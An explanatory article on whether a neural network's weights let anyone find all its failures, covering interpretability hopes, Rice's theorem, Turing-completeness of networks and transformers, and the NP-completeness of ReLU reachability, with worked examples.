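# Can a neural network's behaviour on every input be predicted from its weights?

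## What is claimed when people say the weights contain every failure?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the order of the operations and how many numbers each one uses. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI writes that it designs the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge", and that the result is a web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

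When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the network then computes a fixed function of its input. Chatbots usually choose each word partly by chance, but if we count the random numbers as part of the input, the same input always gives the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines. The weights therefore already determine every failure the network will have on any input, so some researchers hope that studying the weights carefully enough could reveal those failures before they happen.

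We can predict a very small network's behaviour on every input by reading its weights. Consider a network with one input and two neurons that computes f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU(z), the most common source of nonlinearity in neural networks, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's input weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are both 1. Anyone who reads these weights can see, without running the network, that f(x) is the absolute value of x, so no input produces a negative output.

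The weights play the role that code plays in an ordinary program. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what steps a trained network carries out internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compares the small parts of a network with assembly instructions, the lowest level of ordinary code. Programmers rarely work at that level, but with effort they can check any claim about the program against it. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network comes without variable names, comments or a programmer who meant something by it. This doesn't matter for the theorems about programs, which require only a finite text that determines what the machine does.

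### Reading code and running it

A program might take two whole numbers a and b, each stored in 32 bits, and return 1000 / (a − b). It would fail only when a equals b, because division by zero is undefined.

A tester who runs the program on randomly chosen pairs is doing dynamic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from runs on particular inputs. Each random pair has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting the fault, so there is about a 99.98% chance that a million runs will all succeed and leave it undetected. A colleague who reads the code and asks when a − b can be zero is doing static analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the code without running it on particular inputs. She finds the fault in seconds and can identify all 4.3 billion failing pairs from it.

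That contrast makes reading the weights attractive. Testing a chatbot is dynamic analysis, and the failures people worry about most may be as rare among possible inputs as equal pairs are among random pairs.

### Where the hope comes from

The best-known statement of this hope is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers wanted good reason to believe that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and they thought a complete list of the model's features would be a promising tool. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a dog's snout or the French language. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Someone with the complete list could make claims about all of the model's features, and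 so come closer to saying that certain kinds of circuit exist nowhere in the model.

According to the paper, such a statement would be more useful if it claimed that no feature for deception takes part in particular circuits. Finding that a model has no such feature at all would not be enough, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. The claim would also have to hold for inputs unlike the training data. Listing a model's features is hard because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, which is the "superposition" in the paper's title.

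Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly a year later that safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold even for the worst input anyone could find, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over typical inputs. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea "vague, highly speculative". He also thought that it might need to cover only "deliberate" failures rather than every failure, though he did not know how to define that restriction formally.

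Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the same idea "enumerative safety". In their example, researchers break a network into all its components, find no mechanism that relates to bioweapons, and conclude that the model "probably" cannot tell users how to make them. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, uses the most confident wording. It writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that whatever happens in a model is "right there" in the network of its calculations, and that all of it would be open to view "if we just knew how to look". In the same essay, Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

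Research on large models has not yet produced a method that fulfils this hope. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of work from 2024, keeps the long-term aim of ruling out some very harmful behaviour. It reports safety-relevant features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but states that the work does not show any feature to be useful for safety.

The disagreement became public in late 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of narrower tasks with measurable results. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although they could not rule out success with more time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been firmer in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers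 organisation 80,000 Hours. He saw no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want".

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, took the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, arguing that such understanding stays useful when the models change, though he granted that the goal might not be possible. He wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far. A commenter on the essay wrote that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

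Some researchers still have this hope. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using methods from statistical physics to show when one can safely ignore the fine detail inside a network. They hope to deliver "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They find it unclear whether current methods are enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

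### Determination is not search

The statement that the weights contain every failure can mean two different things. The first is a claim about determination, that the weights and the input together determine the output. This is true nearly by definition, and it is all that follows from having the file. The second is a claim about search, that some feasible procedure takes the weights and either finds every failing input or establishes that there is none. A procedure is feasible if somebody could actually supply the time and computing power it needs to finish. In Goodfire's sentence, the words "right there" express determination, and "if we just knew how to look" implies that search is only a matter of skill.

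Multiplication shows why the assumption needs its own argument. Suppose the division program instead returned 1000 / (a × b − N), where a and b are whole numbers greater than 1 and N is a constant in the code. If N is 8,051, the program fails only when a and b are 83 and 97, in either order. Checking that this input fails takes one multiplication, but finding it takes some trial and error, and the work grows quickly as N gets larger. If N is the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes, an ordinary computer can still do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows how it could recover the primes in any useful time, a difficulty that widely used encryption depends on.

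That program is one line of code, and every digit of N is visible. N determines exactly which inputs fail, so in that sense the program contains all its failures. But a reader who fully understands the line still cannot name a failing input.

The same method works with weights. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 1 only when a and b are both 1, and ReLU(1 − a) swaps 0 and 1. An engineer can combine these two functions into any logic circuit, including one that multiplies two numbers digit by digit and compares the product with N. That circuit is a neural network with the digits of N among its weights, and it outputs 1 when its input encodes two factors of N and 0 otherwise.

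Primality can be tested quickly, so a reader can learn that N has factors, and therefore that a failing input exists, without being able to find one. The yes-or-no question also becomes hard if the inputs are limited to values of a between 2 and some bound k, because anyone who could quickly tell whether a failure exists below any given k could find the smallest factor by repeatedly halving the range.

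The example assumes that factoring is hard, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. An engineer also built this network by hand to make its failures hard to find, so it gives no evidence that training produces anything similar. It does show that the weights can determine every failure without giving anyone a practical way to find them.

### Stating the claim exactly

To say precisely that a network has no failures, someone has to name a set X of inputs to consider and a set B of bad outputs. The claim is then that for every x in X, the output f(x) is not in B, which is an all-input property. X and B together form the specification, which people have to provide because the weights do not contain it.

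The opposite claim is that some x in X has f(x) in B. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of such questions, studies a simple case, whether any input makes the network output zero, so B contains only the number 0. One failing input disproves the all-input property, but successful runs prove it only if they cover all of X. That is rarely possible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^470 passages that are 100 pieces long.

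A verifier is a procedure that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network has no failures. It is sound if it never certifies a network that has a failure, and complete if it certifies every network that has none. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects every network is sound and one that certifies every network is complete.

The small network from the beginning shows how a sensible verifier can be sound yet fail to certify a true property. For x between −1 and 1, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always stays below 1.5, because it equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, adds the two ranges, and concludes that f(x) lies between 0 and 2. That conclusion is correct, but it is too loose to certify the network, because bounding the neurons separately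 ignores the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive.

The last thing to settle is how hard the search is, and here the term "worst case" can mislead. When Olah or Greenspan and colleagues speak of the worst case, they mean the input on which one model behaves worst. In complexity theory, which measures how much time or memory a problem requires, the worst case is the hardest instance of a given size. An instance here is a whole network with its specification, and its size is the length of the text needed to write both down. From here on the term has this meaning. The categories that matter, from easiest to hardest, are these:

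- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check that quickly when it gets the right hint, and for the question "does a failing input exist?" the natural hint is the failing input.
- NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, where the hint and the labour may multiply with every unit added to the size.
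- EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.
- Undecidable problems lie beyond all of these, because no algorithm answers them correctly in every case even with unlimited time and memory, and Rice's theorem places a great many questions about programs among them.

Each of the first four categories includes the one before it. The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving them, and most researchers expect that none exists.

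A small change of design can move a network from one category to another. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions are in P for a network that has no ReLU or similar operation, and so only multiplies by constants and adds. Each question reduces to a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. For networks with ReLU that take a single number as input and have three neurons in a layer, *Fractal Gadgets* proves that the question about a zero output is NP-complete when the inputs are limited to a certain finite set.

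Such results concern the hardest instances and do not show how common those are. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever divides by zero, but any programmer can see that 1000 / (a − b) does when a equals b.

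## Does Rice's theorem apply to neural networks?

No algorithm can check every program for division by zero. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that the same limit applies to almost every question about what programs compute. If his theorem also covers neural networks, no procedure can read an arbitrary network's weights and always determine whether the network has a failure, however long the procedure runs.

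Rice's theorem applies to programs in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation a computer with unlimited memory and time could carry out. Such a program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which need not give an output for every input. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is that every nontrivial semantic property is undecidable.

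Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) state Rice's theorem formally in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, φ_e is the partial function that program e computes, and P is the set of numbers whose programs have a given property. The property is semantic if, whenever φ_m = φ_n, P contains both m and n or neither. If the property is semantic and P is neither empty nor the set of all numbers, then no algorithm decides for every e whether e is in P.

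The theorem covers "the program never outputs 0" because that is a semantic property. It does not cover the syntactic property "the program's text contains a multiplication sign", because one program can double a number by computing 2 × n and another by computing n + n. A text search can check for the sign. Running time also falls outside the theorem, since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which anyone can decide by running the machine for seven steps.

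### The proof

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program a eventually stops on a given input i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program, works out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

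Now suppose that some checker C correctly decides a nontrivial semantic property for every program.

1. Let L be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that L lacks the property. (If L has it, use the opposite property, which C decides equally well with its answers swapped.)
2. Because the property is nontrivial, some program b has it.
3. Given any program a and input i, write a new program t. On an input j, t first runs a on i and throws away the result. It then runs b on j and returns b's output.
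4. If a stops on i, then t always reaches its second part and computes the same function as b. The property is semantic, so t has it.
5. If a never stops on i, then t never gives any output. It computes the same function as L, so it lacks the property.
6. C's answer about t therefore reveals whether a stops on i. Nobody has to run t, and writing its text is easy, so C would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so C cannot exist.

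A short program can ignore its input, search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and output 0 only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists. A checker that could always tell whether a program outputs 0 on some input would therefore settle the conjecture.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program. It does not prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, and a company that wants to release one network needs a proof only about that network. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes a warning about this distinction with its statement of the theorem. A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, overlooked the distinction when it argued that one agent could not reliably establish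 another's properties from its source code. A commenter replied that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts, even though the halting problem is unsolvable in general.

The theorem also permits a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". Step 6 of the proof fails if C can give that answer about t, so a verifier can be sound for all programs as long as it isn't also complete. A search can even find every failure eventually. To learn whether a program ever outputs 0, we can run it on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. This search will reach any input that gives 0, but if no such input exists, it runs forever without establishing that.

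Restricting which programs are allowed also avoids the problem. Another reply to the forum post mentioned Coq, a language whose checker accepts only programs that it can show will stop. However, such a checker also rejects some programs that would stop.

Questions about programs can be undecidable even if the programs always stop. For example, a program can take a whole number n, run a on i for n steps, and output 0 if a has stopped by then and 1 otherwise. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 0 is the halting problem again, because n can take infinitely many values. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) likewise assumes an infinite set of inputs in its undecidability theorem about neural circuits.

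### When a network is Turing-complete

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops. The proof of Rice's theorem does not apply to such networks, because t must run an arbitrary program for as long as that program takes, and no feedforward network can do that. A Turing-complete system needs a loop that can continue without limit and a memory that can grow without limit. A recurrent network has the loop because it feeds its own state back in at every step. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed how to give it the memory by storing data in the digits of a number.

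The computer they imitated was a Turing machine. It has a tape of cells without end, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use the Siegelmann–Sontag device to store a tape of bits u₁, u₂, …, uₙ as the number

x = (2u₁ + 1)/4 + (2u₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2uₙ + 1)/4ⁿ.

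Each bit 0 becomes the base-4 digit 1, and each bit 1 becomes the digit 3. The bits 101 become the digits 3, 1, 3, which give 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

Ordinary binary would not work. In binary, 0.0111… with ones forever is the same number as 0.1, so two different tapes would share one code. Reading the first bit would also require an output that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and the output of a ReLU network can't jump. With the digits 1 and 3, a tape that begins with 0 has a code between 0.25 and 0.5, and a tape that begins with 1 has a code between 0.75 and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous rise from 0 to 1, so two neurons can read the first bit:

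first bit = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3).

For x = 0.859375 this gives 1.4375 − 0.4375 = 1, so the first bit is 1. To remove that bit, the network computes 4x − 3 = 0.4375, which encodes the remaining bits 01. To put a bit u in front, it computes (x + 2u + 1)/4. One such number can hold the tape to the left of the head, and another can hold the tape to the right. To move the head, the network removes the first bit from one number and puts it in front of the bits in the other.

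Bournez and colleagues prove that a network with only four neurons in a layer can simulate any Turing machine when it is applied repeatedly to its own output. If the network simulates a universal machine, which runs any program it receives as data, a single set of weights is enough, because the program is supplied in the starting numbers. Even with complete knowledge of those weights, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the network ever reaches a given region of outputs.

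All of this depends on exact arithmetic. Each cell of the tape takes one base-4 digit, or two bits, so n cells need 2n bits of precision. A 16-bit fraction holds eight cells, and the 64-bit floating-point numbers common in scientific computing hold about 26. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that networks in practice round their internal values to 16 or even 8 bits. This rounding erases the far end of the tape, so the simulation fails.

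Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem directly for recurrent networks, and they list robustness to small input changes among the properties it makes undecidable. Their model of a recurrent network has infinitely many registers, each holding a whole number of any size, and it may run forever. Besides vector operations, it has a simple conventional computer's instructions for counting up, counting down and jumping. Those instructions can run any program without the neural operations, and the proof uses them that way. The result is sound, but it applies to a computer with neural operations added. It doesn't settle what can be decided about a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and fixed precision, and they acknowledge that algorithms may succeed on restricted classes.

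### Transformers that write intermediate steps

Current language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute which token should come next. The software appends the new token and runs the transformer again on the longer text. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice called chain of thought, the repeated runs act as a loop and the growing text acts as a memory.

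Many papers have concluded that transformers are therefore Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, found that most of these proofs let the model grow with the task. In their table of such constructions, every one needs a longer context window (the largest number of tokens the model can read at once) as the task grows, and all but two also need more numerical precision. These proofs describe a family of ever larger models, one for each length of computation, and no single model in the family can perform every computation.

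*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) is one of the two. It fixes the number of bits in the model, but the window has to grow with the memory the computation uses. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs one transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but states that practical transformers have a bounded window. It also states that training may not find suitable weights even if they exist.

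Brösamle and Eckstein stay closer to real models by using the standard attention formula and rounding. The depth and width of their transformers grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the context length. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format would suffice for contexts of up to around 10^38 tokens. Each model still works only up to a limit on running time or memory that its designer chose in advance.

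A single fixed transformer is more limited. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it can write intermediate steps and read text of any length. When the text is long enough, the signals that mark each token's position begin to repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero.

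If the window is fixed as well, the outcome depends on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits. Cui and colleagues compare several methods. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory, so it can't even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. If the software keeps the text in a queue, removing one token from the front and adding one at the back at each step, the memory is proportional to the input's length. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) allows up to two new tokens per step, so the queue can grow and the system becomes Turing-complete. The model might be the same in all three systems.

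### A deployed language model has finitely many inputs

A deployed model has fixed precision and a bounded context. As Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observes, a deterministic model of this kind is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and no other memory. Suppose that its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and its context holds 1,000. The number of different full contexts is

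100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5000.

Shorter inputs add only about a thousandth of a percent to this. A verifier can run the model on each input in turn and check whether any output is in the set B of bad outputs. It can also handle runs that never end. If the software drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, the next token depends only on the window's contents. Those contents must repeat after at most about 10^5000 steps, and from then on the model repeats itself. If the model picks tokens at random, the verifier can follow every token it might pick.

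This procedure always finishes with the right answer, and it works for every network of this type. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to them. The one proviso is that somebody must be able to tell whether a given output is in B. If the model writes computer programs and B consists of those that never stop, the halting problem returns through the specification. (Bounded outputs are finite in number, so a complete table of the answers exists, but there is no general method for filling it in.)

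Nobody could carry the procedure out. A computer that checked 10^18 inputs per second for the age of the universe would get through only about 4 × 10^35 of them. The same reasoning would show that the halting problem doesn't apply to a laptop, since its memory can be in only finitely many states. That is true, but it doesn't help a programmer find out whether a program will stop. The finite-input reply does refute the claim that Rice's theorem makes a deployed model's failures unknowable in principle. How much computation it takes to find them is a separate matter, and complexity theorists have looked for counterparts of Rice's theorem that would address it.

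### Memory and tools

Language models increasingly run as agents, in a loop with software that stores files and executes commands. Schuurmans showed that such a loop can make an existing model part of a universal computer without changing its weights. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a dictionary of named values. In each cycle, the software fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts the symbol under the simulated tape head, and sends the prompt to the model. It then uses simple pattern matching to extract the new values from the reply and stores them.

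The prompts implement a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Only 29 different prompts can occur, so Schuurmans ran the model on all 29, with randomness switched off, and checked that every reply was correct. This proved that the system would simulate the machine correctly for any number of steps.

The essential assumption is that the dictionary has no size limit. The position of the tape head, which the software tracks outside the model, is also a whole number that can grow without limit. A table with 29 rows could replace the model's 540 billion parameters without affecting the theorem. In practice, other models Schuurmans tried failed, and he could not get reliable results from prompts with an "else" branch.

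Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and a few simple tools. The agents' memory may have to grow with the running time, and the researchers choose the transformers' weights to suit the machine being simulated. Real agents are much less exact. In the researchers' test on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, GLM-4.5-Air answered 73% correctly in a single response and 83% when it worked step by step with an external memory.

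Cui and colleagues remark that a system with a tool for running arbitrary Python programs is Turing-complete, whatever transformer it contains. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a program and delete a folder when the program finishes. Whether the agent ever deletes the folder depends on whether the program stops, which nobody can determine from the agent's weights.

So undecidability returns for the whole system if we assume unlimited memory and time. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for neural controllers that work on an unbounded grid. No algorithm can take any two such systems and compute an input length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input. The paper therefore extracts a smaller, discrete controller from the trained network and verifies that controller directly. A real agent has finite storage and running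 time, so its behaviour is also decidable in principle, but by an enumeration even less feasible than the one for the model alone.

Some guarantees hold even with unlimited memory, because the model still receives one of about 10^5000 inputs each time the software calls it. If none of these inputs makes the model issue a delete command, an agent that can delete files only through the model's commands will never delete one, however long it runs and whatever its memory contains. Whether the model has this all-input property is decidable. But people want agents that delete files when they should. For such an agent, the guarantee has to be that situations in which it would wrongly delete files never arise, and that depends on the whole history of the system, including any programs it has run.

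## How hard is it to check one network over a bounded set of inputs?

A feedforward network always stops after a fixed number of layers, so questions about its outputs are decidable. Researchers usually study how much computation these questions take through the reachability problem: given a ReLU network, a region X of inputs and a region B of outputs, does some input in X produce an output in B? If B consists of the bad outputs, "yes" means that some input in X causes a failure, and "no" means that none does.

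The person asking the question defines both regions with linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. For one property, X contains the situations in which another aircraft is close and on a collision course, and B contains the outputs that correspond to the advice "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its present course.

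Such regions contain infinitely many points, so instead of testing each one, a verifier can split the problem into a finite number of cases.

### Checking a small network case by case

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two inputs and three neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

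The output seems to approximate the larger input. It is 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and any output of 10.5 or more counts as a failure.

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it returns 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the output becomes an ordinary linear formula. In this example the first neuron is active everywhere except where both inputs are 0, and there the output is 0.07. The other two neurons give three cases:

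| Second neuron | Third neuron | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07 | 10.04, at (0, 10) |
| active | active | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 10.01, at (10, 0.885) |
| inactive | active | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 10.85, at (10, 0) |

Finding the largest output in each row is a linear program. In the last row, the network fails on the inputs 10 and 0, returning 10.85 instead of 10. The second neuron switches off when x₂ is less than about 9% of x₁, and the output can then be too high. None of the three test inputs fell in that region. Everywhere else on the square, the output is within 0.07 of the larger input.

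This method works for any ReLU network. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and each pattern gives one linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The resulting verifier is sound and complete, and it always finishes. A network with ten ReLU neurons requires solving at most 1,024 programs, however many inputs it has. With 300 neurons, as in each of the aircraft networks, there could be up to about 2 × 10^90 programs.

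The same idea proves that reachability is in NP. An algorithm can check a "yes" answer quickly if it is given the pattern of active neurons, one bit per neuron, because it then only has to solve the linear program for that pattern.

Katz and colleagues had used the failing input itself as the hint, which seems more natural. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange pointed out that a hint must be short, and that the proof hadn't ruled out a network whose only failing inputs took an enormous number of digits to write down. They closed this gap by using the pattern of active neurons as the hint instead. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they added that the failing input works as a hint after all. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a reasonably short description, so if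 any input fails, some failing input is short enough.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Membership in NP limits how hard reachability can be. To show that reachability is among the hardest problems in NP, we can translate a problem already known to be NP-complete, usually 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses that each join three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. If a computer can quickly turn any such formula into a reachability question with the same answer, then a fast general method for reachability would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

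Take this formula:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃).

The network has one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. Each clause becomes one neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals). The result is 0 if at least one literal is 1, and it is 1 if all three are 0, so it measures how badly the input violates the clause. For the three clauses this gives

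v₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),
v₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1),
v₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1).

Inputs between 0 and 1 cause a problem. If every input is ½, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so no clause counts as violated in any 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one. We can't use the region X to exclude such inputs, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

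The network therefore adds a penalty for each input, p = min(x, 1 − x), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Two neurons can compute it, since for x between 0 and 1

min(x, 1 − x) = ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½).

The output subtracts all the violations and penalties from 1:

y = ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − p₁ − p₂ − p₃).

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Violations v₁, v₂, v₃ | Sum of penalties | Output y |
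|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first input satisfies the formula and gives 1. The second makes the middle clause false and gives 0. The output reaches 1 only if every violation and every penalty is 0, which means each input value is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the output can reach 1 exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

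A formula with n variables and m clauses needs m + 2n + 1 neurons, and a computer can write down their weights about as fast as it can read the formula. Reachability is therefore NP-complete. As with the factoring network, understanding every weight does not by itself show whether the output ever reaches 1.

If the formula can't be satisfied, the output is 0 for every input. An argument in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) carries over to this network if each clause uses three different variables. Rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, gives an assignment that must make some clause false. Before rounding, each literal in that clause equalled the penalty on its variable, so the clause's violation was at least 1 minus those three penalties. Adding the penalties back gives a total of at least 1, so the output is 0.

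The largest output is therefore either 1 or 0, so even a crude estimate of it would settle the puzzle. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard.

Katz and colleagues published the first proof of this kind for ReLU networks. Their theorem was right, but the penalty they used to admit only inputs very close to 0 or 1 did not work. For a tiny number ε, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noted that every input between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = ½, for example, both terms are 0, so setting all inputs to ½ would have made every formula look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected the penalty in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange independently corrected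 it by using min(x, 1 − x).

### How simple can a hard network be?

Even simple networks are hard to check, so engineers can't avoid the difficulty just by leaving out unusual features. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, such as the network above without its final ReLU. They also show that it is NP-hard even when the weights take only three values: zero, any one positive number and any one negative number.

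Limiting the number of inputs helps more. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons could have up to 2^1,000 patterns, but with only two inputs, at most about 500,000 of them can occur. A verifier can list those and solve a linear program for each. With 20 inputs, the limit rises above 10^41. In general, the number of linear pieces grows roughly as the number of neurons per layer raised to the power of inputs times hidden layers, so checking is fast in theory if the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that for every method, there are some networks on which it can't do much better than listing the pieces, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved but widely used assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time.

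Checking a network can be hard even when it has only one input, if the number of layers can grow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that reachability is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input that can be any number between 0 and 1. The proof uses that input to store a truth value for every variable in a logical formula, with the same base-4 digits as the Turing machine's tape. The network checks the formula's clauses one after another, so a longer formula makes it deeper but no wider.

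Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and a network that decoded them anyway might falsely indicate that a satisfying assignment exists. The paper's solution is a subnetwork two neurons wide whose output is zero only very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. At width 1, by contrast, reachability is easy, because the network's output either never falls or never rises as the input grows, and it has few linear pieces. Nobody yet knows whether reachability is easy at widths 2 and 3 over the whole interval.

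Bournez and colleagues also use a network of width 4, but theirs simulates a Turing machine for a limited number of steps. The network uses one of its four running values to record errors. At each step it checks the next base-4 digit and adds nothing to this value if the digit is 1 or 3. An input of 0.6, for example, begins with the digit 2, which produces an error of 0.4. The recorded error never returns to zero once it is above zero, and B contains only outputs with no recorded error. Restricting a network's width therefore does not make checking it easy, and applying the same network repeatedly makes the problem even harder.

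### Does allowing some tolerance help?

Exact questions can seem too strict, because computers round their results and few people care whether an output is 10.5 or 10.4999. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output is within δ of B, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ from B. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

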